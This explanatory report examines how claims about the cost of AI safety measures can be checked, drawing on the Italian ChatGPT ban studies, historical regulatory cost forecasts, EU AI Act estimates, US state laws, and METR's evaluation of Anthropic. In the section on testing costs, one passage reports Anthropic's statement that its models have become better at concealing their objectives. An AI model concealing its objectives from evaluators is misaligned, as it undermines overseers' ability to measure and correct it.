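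Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, applied this method to more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that the number of finished software versions released by Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Few users release a finished version on any given day, however, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The study's other measures of output did not change significantly.

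*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper. It covers over 36,000 users and no longer shows an overall loss. The table converts both papers' results into percentages of the average, with 95% intervals based on the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the ban | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 paper: chance of a software release, users with an organisation, two days | −50% | −91% to −9% |
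| 2024 paper: chance of any productive activity, all users, four days | +3% | −4% to +9% |
| Same, less experienced users | +8% | −1% to +17% |
| Same, experienced users | −3% | −13% to +6% |

Less experienced programmers also had more of their proposed changes accepted during the ban, a result that remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down. To check their method, they pretended that the ban had started a week earlier, and then before Easter 2022. Neither date produced a similar pattern. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses France and Portugal for comparison. It also follows programmers after the ban ended, as another check, because a real effect should fade when access returns.

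The later results suggest that losing ChatGPT had a small, possibly positive, short-term effect on most users. An estimator who had read only the 2023 paper could have concluded that the loss halves programmers' output.

### Share prices during the ban

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the same ban to study share prices. Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could more easily do or assist performed about 9% worse during the ban than less exposed companies. Buying shares in the most exposed industries and betting against the least exposed would have lost 1.50% in three days and 5.48% over the whole ban.

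The 9% is the gap between exposed companies and the others, so it doesn't measure Italy's total loss. Suppose exposed companies make up half of the market's value. If their shares fell by 9% and the others didn't move, the market lost 4.5%. The gap would also be 9% if exposed companies fell by 4.5% and the others rose by 4.5%, perhaps because the ban protected them from new competitors, but then the market would have lost nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the market as a whole, and they acknowledge that they can't accurately estimate what it would have done without the ban.

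The gap also seems too large to reflect a month without one tool. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned no profit for a month. Investors may have feared lasting restrictions on AI in Italy. That would fit the finding that the exposed companies' shares didn't clearly recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues make a narrower and more convincing comparison in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts used AI less during the ban and issued fewer forecasts. Because both groups covered the same companies, news about those companies can't easily explain the difference.

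### How a ban differs from a planned safety measure

The ban was useful to researchers because it was sudden and unrelated to programmers' output. Developers planning a safety measure, by contrast, can warn customers, test it on a few of them and fix problems before extending it to everyone. They also usually adopt a measure because of something they have learned about the model, and what they have learned may affect sales or performance even without the measure.

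The ban also removed a whole product, while most safety measures make a product slightly slower, weaker or more expensive. Taking 1% of the ban's effect won't give the effect of a filter that blocks 1% of questions, because those questions may be unusually valuable or hardly matter.

The Italian studies measured losses to users and other companies, not to OpenAI. Users could get around the ban with software that hid their location, or switch to other AI tools, including GitHub's programming assistant. ChatGPT had also been out for only four months when the ban began. Programmers who now leave whole projects to AI agents would probably lose much more from a similar ban.

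### Bounds and expert estimates

Without a good comparison, an estimator can still work out the range of possible answers. Suppose six of ten developers take a measure, and it delays them by two weeks on average. If we assume only that it would have delayed each of the other four by between zero and 12 weeks, the average delay for all ten lies between 1.2 and 6 weeks. If we also assume that the four skipped it because it would have delayed them at least as long as it delayed the others, the lower bound rises to two weeks. That extra assumption may be wrong, since perhaps the four just cared less about safety, and the narrower range is only as reliable as the assumption.

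Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their 2024 results as a lower bound on the ban's effect, because some Italians evaded it. If 40% of users kept their access and behaved as usual, the measured effect would be 60% of the effect on those who lost it. But evading the ban took time, and the 2023 paper suggested that this explained the brief fall in software releases. In that case, part of the measured loss came from time spent evading the ban, and the loss from not having ChatGPT could have been smaller than the estimate.

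Structured expert estimates can help when there are no data. The organiser divides the cost into parts, asks several engineers separately for a low, middle and high figure for each, and has them explain large differences before they revise their answers. The experts' range of $4 million to $15 million for OpenAI's investigation shows why dividing up the cost is useful. The low figure applies if OpenAI used its older chips and the high figure if it used newer ones, so the middle estimate of $7 million implies that nearly three quarters of the work ran on the older chips. OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty by disclosing which chips it used.

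Organisers can also test experts on similar questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. But few such questions exist for a precaution that nobody has taken, and the engineers who know the systems best usually work for the company that decided against it.

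## How accurate have industry forecasts of compliance costs been?

When researchers have checked what a rule actually cost, industry's forecast has usually been too high, sometimes several times too high. But most of the evidence concerns forecasts by the regulators who wrote the rules, which have been too high in some cases and too low in others. AI laws are too new to check this way, so older industries are the best guide to how far to trust a new forecast.

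### Forecasts and results

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost estimates made before a rule took effect (ex ante) with estimates made afterwards (ex post) for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. For total cost, 14 forecasts were too high and three were too low. A forecast counted as accurate if the later estimate fell within its stated range or, for a single-figure forecast, within 25% of that figure, as the paper's 1999 version explains. All the forecasts came from regulators, who often rely on the affected industry for data.

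The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for the US Congress, looked at eight workplace rules. A consultant to the safety regulator OSHA had forecast that limits on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, would cost about $1 billion. The industry spent between $228 million and $278 million. Textile mills spent about $83 million a year to reduce cotton dust, compared with a forecast of $280 million, and metal foundries spent $6 million a year to reduce formaldehyde, compared with a forecast of $11.4 million. Hospitals spent slightly more than the forecast $23.7 million a year to protect staff from ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, partly because many went further than the rule required.

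The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2014) re-examined five of its own rules and found the evidence too thin for broad conclusions. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, later reviewed research on 13 EPA rules, including those five. Of the five, the EPA had probably overestimated at least part of the cost of three and underestimated the cost of a rule on locomotives, for at least some types of locomotive. It was unclear whether the EPA had overestimated or underestimated the cost of the fifth, a rule on arsenic in drinking water.

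*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes two older studies that checked industry's own forecasts. In 1980 the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett examined forecasts of capital spending under five rules from the 1970s, and found that industry's forecast was too high in four cases and the EPA's in three. In 1997 Hart Hodges found that all 12 of the forecasts he examined were too high, 11 of them by more than double. Harrington and colleagues point out that he compared some early forecasts with later forecasts, so his results probably overstate the errors. Simpson also summarises a 2005 review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which found that regulators' errors were much more evenly balanced between overestimates and underestimates.

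| Study | Rules compared | Forecast too high | About right or unclear | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges (industry forecasts) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| EPA, 2014 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some rules twice. OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, for example.

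### Sulphur dioxide permits

The best-known overestimate concerns acid rain. In 1990 Congress limited the sulphur dioxide that American power stations could emit and let them trade one-ton permits. Industry had forecast costs as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits cost about $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999, so the forecast looks 10 to 20 times too high.

However, a permit's price shows roughly what it costs to avoid one more ton after companies have paid for their equipment. Total spending was much closer to forecasts. According to Fraas and colleagues, power stations spent about $700–900 million a year in 1995 and 1996, and the EPA had forecast between $700 million and $1.5 billion. The EPA's forecast was therefore 0.8 to 2.1 times the actual cost, depending on which ends of those ranges we compare. An advocate can use the same programme to argue that forecasts are about right or 20 times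 too high.

The cost per ton fell for several reasons. Engineers had expected scrubbers, which clean a power station's exhaust, to remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide, but they typically removed about 95%. Some stations also found that low-sulphur coal could make up 40% of their fuel mix instead of the expected 5%. Railway deregulation and other changes unrelated to the law cut emissions by about two million tons. Power stations would have made those cuts anyway, so they shouldn't count as a cost or benefit of the law.

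### Why forecasts miss

Forecasters usually assume that companies will use equipment already on the market to comply. But within a year of the vinyl chloride rule, plastics makers had a new process for stripping the gas out of their product. Foundries mostly switched to resins containing less formaldehyde, although OSHA had based its cost estimate on better ventilation. OSHA knew about the resins, but it had to convince the courts that companies could comply, so it relied on proven equipment. Forecasters were further off about a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, in cattle. They expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers destroyed three. AI safety measures can also become much cheaper within a year, as Anthropic's classifiers did.

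Some of these savings depend on companies having time to find them. Manufacturers were looking for substitutes during the two years the US government spent preparing its rule on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If the rule had taken effect at once, it would probably have cost more. So when an industry wins a delay by forecasting high costs, the delay itself can bring costs below the forecast.

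Actual costs also fall below forecasts when companies don't do what a rule requires, and the low spending then doesn't show that the intended protection was cheap. OSHA expected lead smelters to invest $150 million in 1992 dollars, but by early 1994 they had invested at most $20 million. They mostly relied on respirators and better hygiene instead of cleaning the air, and lead levels in the plants stayed well above the limit. In the 1999 version of their study, Harrington and colleagues found that compliance differed substantially from the plan in four of the 12 cases where the forecast of total costs was too high.

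Wrong baselines cause the same kind of error. OSHA overestimated how many textile workers the cotton dust rule would affect, and how heavily workers were exposed to asbestos before it set limits. When the problem is smaller than estimated, a rule costs less but also achieves less. This may be why *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits across 34 comparisons.

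Finally, companies have a reason to exaggerate costs when they oppose a rule. Exaggeration is hard to prove, because an honest forecast would often be too high as well. A company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may still change, so it quotes the price of a standard solution. Criticism then pushes regulators' estimates further up, because companies complain when a figure is too low and hardly anyone complains when it is too high.

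A company can also gain from understating costs if a rule would hurt its rivals more. The chemical company DuPont held patents on several substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals and may have seen the ban as a chance to win market share. An AI developer that already runs expensive safety tests could have a similar reason to call them affordable.

### Underestimates and famous cases

Some forecasts were also clearly too low. A US rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast. Fraas and colleagues found that the EPA had probably overestimated the cost per unit (such as a car or a ton of pollution) for four rules and underestimated it for two, at least for some of the companies or products affected. The EPA had also expected fuel makers to produce large amounts of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They never did so at commercial scale, which made the renewable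 fuel rule more expensive to comply with.

The rules that researchers can study aren't typical either. Eight of the 25 rules in Harrington and colleagues' 1999 version used tradable permits or charges, which are rare among regulations but leave a public record of prices. Regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight. These rules let companies choose the cheapest way to comply, so we should expect a smaller overestimate when a rule prescribes a particular test or filter. Forecasts of unit cost for EPA and OSHA rules, most of which don't use permits or charges, were too low about as often as too high.

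Experts' memories are another source of bias. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts, several of whom named rules that they thought had clearly cost more or less than expected. The researchers could find no detailed evidence for some of these.

Most of these studies count only direct spending and leave out managers' time, interrupted production and new products that companies never developed. Some economic models suggest that the long-run cost of regulation to society is 30–50% higher than direct spending. A forecast that was 20% too high for direct costs would still be too low overall if it left out indirect costs equal to 40% of the true direct cost.

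By contrast, large public projects such as stadiums, railways and weapons usually cost more than planned, and overruns are especially common in first-of-a-kind projects. Fitting a well-understood filter to a chatbot may resemble pollution control, where costs tend to fall. But Jan Leike expects today's alignment techniques to fail on far more capable models, so making those models safe looks more like a first-of-a-kind project, such as building a new type of aircraft.

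### The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act and published a study of its likely costs by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the study estimated that compliance would cost 17% of AI investment. The estimate was based on a system that costs about €170,000 to develop and needs about €29,000 of work to meet the Act's requirements.

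Three months later, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The annual cost would exceed €10 billion by 2025. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

CEPS (2021) replied in September, after the figure had made headlines, that Mueller had based his numbers on its own study, so the two disagreed mostly about how to apply the same 17%. The Act's expensive requirements cover only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and the Commission expected these to be 5–15% of all AI systems. If €10 billion is 17% of the spending that the rules affect, that spending is about €59 billion a year. If high-risk systems made up 10%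 of the market, Europe would have to invest €590 billion a year in AI, which is implausible. Mueller's figure makes sense only if nearly all AI spending bears the full cost.

The table keeps the €59 billion and the 17% and changes only the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI spending bears the full 17% | €10 billion |
| 15% of spending does | €1.5 billion |
| 5% of spending does | €0.5 billion |
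| 10% of spending does, but companies would do half the work anyway | €0.5 billion |

The last row matters because the 17% applies to a company that starts from nothing. A bank that already tests its lending software and keeps records of the results has less left to do. But high-risk systems may cost more to build than others, so their share of spending could be above 15%.

Mueller's forecast that investment would fall by almost 20% has the same weakness. If a tenth of AI spending is high-risk, abandoning every high-risk project would reduce total investment by only 10%. To reach almost 20%, the Act would also have to discourage many projects that it barely regulates. This could happen if companies were unsure which systems counted as high-risk, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

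Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, adds that a typical small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. The CEPS study put the cost of a new quality-management system at €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to almost exactly €400,000, so the figure applies to a firm that has no such system and pays the highest price for one. That firm could spread most of the cost over any later products. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* examines costs for individual organisations and also criticises the Commission's own analysis.

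Nobody can yet compare these forecasts with results. Mueller's five-year forecast period ended in 2025, before the high-risk duties applied to anyone, so companies had paid only for preparation and for the few parts of the Act already in force. The forecast was far too high for that period, mainly because he expected the law to arrive sooner. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, used the same figure in the title of an opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. She was writing about makers of machines and medical devices, so her figure may come from a different estimate.

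### Savings from the Digital Omnibus

The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to a National Law Review report that month. The proposal, published by the Council of the EU, would also allow more real-world testing and give one EU office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models.

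When the Commission proposed the wider package of digital reforms in November 2025, it forecast that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The figure also covers changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so only part of it comes from the AI Act.

A forecast of savings depends on the same baseline as a forecast of costs. Postponing the high-risk duties for 16 months saves about €1.3 billion if they would have cost €1 billion a year, and about €13 billion if they would have cost €10 billion a year. The larger saving is more than twice what the Commission claimed for the whole package. The Commission's figure covers only administrative work, which is one part of the cost of compliance, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. Companies that had already prepared for August 2026 can't recover what they spent, and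 those that comply later save much less on one-off work than on recurring work.

### California and New York

Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, mostly predicted its effects without estimating how much they would cost. In August 2024 OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic, which the bill would also have covered, thought the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

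A year later Newsom signed SB 53, and in December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Both laws require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (due in January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
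| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

No developer appears to have published what it spends to comply with SB 53. The extra cost is probably small, because the largest developers were already publishing safety plans and test results before the law required them. Ten more staff at $500,000 each would cost a company $5 million a year, or about 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its average rate in the first nine months of 2026. Developers should be able to reuse much of the paperwork for the RAISE Act, so that law should add less cost than SB 53.

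OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco and released several frontier models in 2026. This is evidence against the idea that any state law on frontier AI would drive developers away, but it is a poor test of what opponents said about SB 1047, because they objected mainly to the threat of lawsuits and to duties that SB 53 left out. Under SB 1047, a 10% fine on a model that used $1 billion of compute would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The low cost of SB 53 also doesn't show that audits or a shutdown requirement would have been cheap.

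### Discounting a new claim

Past errors can help to adjust a new forecast. The simplest method is:

expected cost = claimed cost × (past actual cost ÷ past forecast)

Suppose an AI trade group claims that a new testing rule will cost its members $100 million a year. The table applies four results from the Office of Technology Assessment's study to that claim. It leaves out the result for lead because the smelters never installed most of the equipment.

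| Past rule | Actual ÷ forecast | The $100 million claim becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | 0.25 | $25 million |
| Cotton dust | 0.30 | $30 million |
| Formaldehyde | 0.53 | $53 million |
| Ethylene oxide (assuming a 10% overrun) | 1.10 | $110 million |

The average ratio is 0.54, which suggests a cost of about $54 million. But adding just one more case, the brake-light rule, which cost twice its forecast, raises the average to 0.83 and the estimate to $83 million. A range of $25 million to $200 million describes this evidence much better than either average.

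The result also depends on whether forecasts are divided by actual costs or actual costs by forecasts. Many studies divide each forecast by the actual cost. For the four rules in the table, this gives an average of about 2.5, and dividing $100 million by 2.5 gives only $40 million. Simpson explains why this method can mislead. Suppose a regulator forecasts $100 million for each of two rules, and they cost $50 million and $150 million. Its forecasts are right on average, but they are 2 and 0.67 times the actual costs. Those ratios average 1.33, so dividing the next forecast by 1.33 gives a figure that is too low.

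Counting how many forecasts were too high can mislead in a similar way. If five rules are each forecast to cost $100 million, but four cost $75 million and the fifth costs $200 million, then four of the five forecasts were too high but the total was exactly right. Costs often follow this pattern because they can fall only so far below a forecast but can rise far above it. Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecasts and results and could not rule out that the forecasts were unbiased. With so few pairs, he could easily have missed a moderate bias. He concluded that inaccuracy was a bigger problem than bias.

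The trade group's claim may need a larger discount than the table suggests, since the table's forecasts came from a regulator or its consultant. If Hodges's results for industry apply, the rule would probably cost less than $50 million. But his cases, like the others, come from factories and farms, and no research shows that AI developers exaggerate by the same amount. Developers could also double their figures if they expected everyone to halve them.

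It's better to correct a known error before applying a general discount. Multiplying Mueller's €10 billion by the ratios in the table gives €2.5–11 billion. Correcting the share of AI spending that the rules cover lowers the €10 billion to about €1 billion, and the same ratios then give €0.25–1.1 billion. The lower end may discount some errors twice, because the old ratios already reflect mistakes about how many companies or workers a rule would affect. A company's own records that outsiders can check are better evidence than any ratio from another industry.

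## How can a claim that a safety measure costs too much be checked?

Outsiders can check much of such a claim with public information. Checking the rest requires records that only the company holds, and at least one developer has begun to show some of these to independent evaluators.

### Six checks

1. Make the claim specific. "Outside testing costs too much" leaves open which tests, compared with what baseline, and in what unit. "Four weeks of outside tests would delay each launch by two weeks compared with our present plan" is a claim that evidence can support or refute.
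2. Separate the marginal cost from the total. A company that already employs testers and keeps secure computers for them should count only what the new measure would add.
3. Look for a rival that already takes the measure. If a rival of similar size does so and still competes, the company needs to explain why its own costs would be higher. It may have a good explanation, since companies tend to adopt the measures that are cheapest for them.
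4. Compare what the company tells lawmakers with what it tells investors. If it predicts heavy losses at a hearing, its next report to shareholders should warn of them too.
5. Ask how much of the cost would remain if every rival took the measure, as a rule for the whole industry would require.
6. Inspect internal schedules and compute logs. Records from before the dispute are the most useful, because nobody wrote them to win an argument.

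### What does safety testing cost?

Scott Alexander's November 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of the tests that bills such as California's SB 53 call for. He put METR's yearly budget at $5 million and that of Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, at $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a large developer to do the same work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He guessed that outside audits and tracking the location of chips might add another 1%.

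The $25 million still looks reasonable a year later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic that autumn took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, that comes to about $260,000. Even if answering questions and removing secrets took Anthropic's employees four times as long as the study took METR's staff, the total would be about $1.3 million.

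That study relied on internal data and about fifteen interviews, so hands-on tests for dangerous abilities would cost more, as would a permanent team. According to 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Anthropic has given six METR staff computers, desks and nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. At the same assumed rate, six people would cost $3 million a year, so $25 million would pay for eight such teams for a year.

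Alexander's figure of $25 billion for training costs looks far too high. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-6. Running 100,000 chips for three months would cost about $1.1 billion at $5 per chip-hour, the top of the price range in experts' estimates of what OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation cost. This leaves out failed runs, experiments, data and staff, but they would have to cost more than 20 times as much as the run to bring the total to $25 billion.

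He also compared a yearly budget with the cost of a single model. A developer's yearly compute bill is a better comparison. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), which covers Anthropic's share filing, reports that Anthropic spent the equivalent of 160% of its $4.6 billion revenue on compute and infrastructure in 2025, and 48% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

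| What the $25 million is compared with | Size | Testing's share |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's forecast for training GPT-6 | $25–75 billion | 0.03–0.1% |
| 100,000 chips for three months | $1.1 billion | 2.3% |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.3 billion | 0.34% |
| The same, first half of 2026 at a yearly rate | $15.6 billion | 0.16% |

Someone who wants testing to look cheap can therefore quote 0.03%, and an opponent can quote 2.3%, for the same $25 million.

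### How much depends on delay

The 1% that people at the labs suggested is harder to check, because most of it is never billed. Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. It was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $185 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10%, and half of the increase would be profit. Each day of delay would then cost about $9 million in lost profit, so three days would cost more than a year of testing.

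If Anthropic launches four such models a year, the total depends almost entirely on how long the tests hold up each one.

| Delay to each launch | Testing plus lost profit, per year | Share of yearly compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | 0.16% |
| One week | About $280 million | 1.8% |
| Four weeks | About $1 billion | 7% |

On these assumptions, the labs' 1% corresponds to a delay of three or four days per launch. Alexander concedes that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and a 10% cost would require a delay of about six weeks per launch. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether testing is on the critical path, which a launch plan would show much better than a budget.

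Treating delay as money can also hide its effect on a race. Alexander calculates that if safety rules add 2% to training costs, an American lead of ten times China's compute shrinks to 9.8 times. He equates the tenfold lead with one to two years, so by that measure the added 2% shortens the lead by three to six days. But if safety tests delay every American launch by four weeks, America's lead in released models shrinks by four weeks, however little the tests cost.

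Much of the lost profit would disappear if all developers adopted the measure together. Suppose three quarters of the extra profit from a new model would come from customers won from rivals. A rule that delayed every developer by the same week would then cost an average developer about $16 million instead of $63 million. Developers may already be adopting some measures together. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. A rival that claims outside evaluation is too expensive now has to explain why Anthropic can afford it.

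### Objections to the estimate

A developer that spends $200 million a year on compute couldn't ignore a cost of $25 million, which would be an eighth of its compute spending. This is a reason not to apply Alexander's percentage to every developer. It doesn't undermine his figure, because he was writing about laws that cover only the largest companies.

His figure also leaves out the risk that outsiders leak what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that let them run public models at its expense, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. If a leak of a developer's training methods would cost $10 billion, and outside access added a 0.1% chance of one each year, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, which would add 40%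 to a budget of $25 million.

Some of the cost falls on people other than the developer. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. A developer's accounts would therefore show only part of what a METR assessment cost. If a law required such assessments everywhere, donors might not be able to pay for them all.

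Testing may also take longer in future. Nolan reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If testers need twice as long to reach the same confidence, a test that now fits within the slack in a launch schedule might delay the launch.

### Unaffordable or just unwelcome?

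A company that calls a safety measure unaffordable may mean that it would run out of money, or only that it would earn less or fall behind a rival. To tell which, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The finance chief would work out which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash and its employees' pay.

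At $9 million a day, a 90-day delay to one model would cost Anthropic about $810 million. The company had about $132 billion in cash in the middle of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, enough to cover that cost more than 160 times. It has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing capacity, and a lasting fall in growth could make those commitments hard to meet, but one such delay wouldn't bankrupt it. If Anthropic said it couldn't afford the delay, it would have to mean that it feared losing its lead, and checking that would require evidence about rivals' progress and customers' behaviour.

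A finance chief's model of this kind would also be useful evidence later. If the company told lawmakers that a month's delay would be ruinous, the lawmakers could ask to see what it had told its board.

### Who gains from a high or a low figure?

A company gains by overstating a safety measure's cost when it opposes a rule requiring the measure or wants credit for caution. Past forecasts suggest that industries often overstate what rules will cost. A company selling shares has reason to understate the cost, because investors pay less for a business they expect to hold back its products.

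Supporters of a rule also have motives to understate its cost. Alexander, who says he worries about AI safety, was arguing that safety rules cost too little to affect the race with China. Evaluators, even those who charge nothing, would gain work and influence if more laws required evaluation. But Alexander showed his inputs, so readers can replace the ones that turned out to be wrong.

A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, such as when a company opposing a rule admits that it could comply in a week, or a company selling shares admits that a precaution delayed it by a month. Anthropic's shifting forecasts of harm from the Pentagon dispute show how much a claim can depend on its audience.

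### What Anthropic told investors

According to Sharma, Anthropic writes in its share filing that a specialist team checks for abilities that could help cyberattackers before each release, and that these assessments may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. The article also reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to protect its models' weights from theft.

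The warning is weak evidence because it contains no figure, and companies list possible losses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if the losses occur. The statement about the delay is better evidence because it describes something that had already happened, and a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors about such facts. Still, a regulator may not have checked it. Anthropic states on the filing's cover, as US law requires, that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged the document's accuracy.

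The delay in the prospectus is probably the six-week one that Amodei announced on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. EconoTimes' account of the prospectus mentions only protection against theft as a reason for the delay, while Amodei also mentioned alignment and called the delay "very substantial". Both descriptions can be true, and each suits its audience. If it was the same delay, investors already knew about much of it before 30 November, so the rise in the share price that day is even weaker evidence of what the delay cost.

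Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to accept real costs for safety in the filing, because it wants to sound as normal as possible. We would expect this from a company selling shares. But on the filing's cover, Anthropic also plainly warns that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. An investor could reasonably conclude that the company will sometimes give up profit.

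Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on techtrenches.dev, objects that a company that promises to slow down only if every rival verifiably does will never have to, because at least one rival never will. The writer admits he can't prove this was the intention.

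A conditional promise like this is easier to believe if the company says what it would accept as evidence that its rivals are holding back, and supports laws that would bind them all. Amodei has proposed such laws. If a company says a safety measure costs too much only if it acts alone, but also opposes a rule for everyone, competition can't be its only reason for objecting.

### What METR could see, and what it could publish

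METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outsiders can check a developer's claims about itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each kind of training, and test scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

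Some of the records METR used would help to estimate the cost of safety, though METR wasn't studying that. Brinsa notes that METR learned when models became available to most Anthropic employees. Safety work after that date could have delayed the public launch by at most the time between the two dates.

The study also showed how an evaluator can compare a company's public and private figures. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of that report, which gave a central estimate of just under two, and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator could check a cost claim the same way. If a company told lawmakers that a test takes "up to eight weeks" while its own planners expected three, the evaluator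 could reveal the difference without publishing the plan.

However, readers have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

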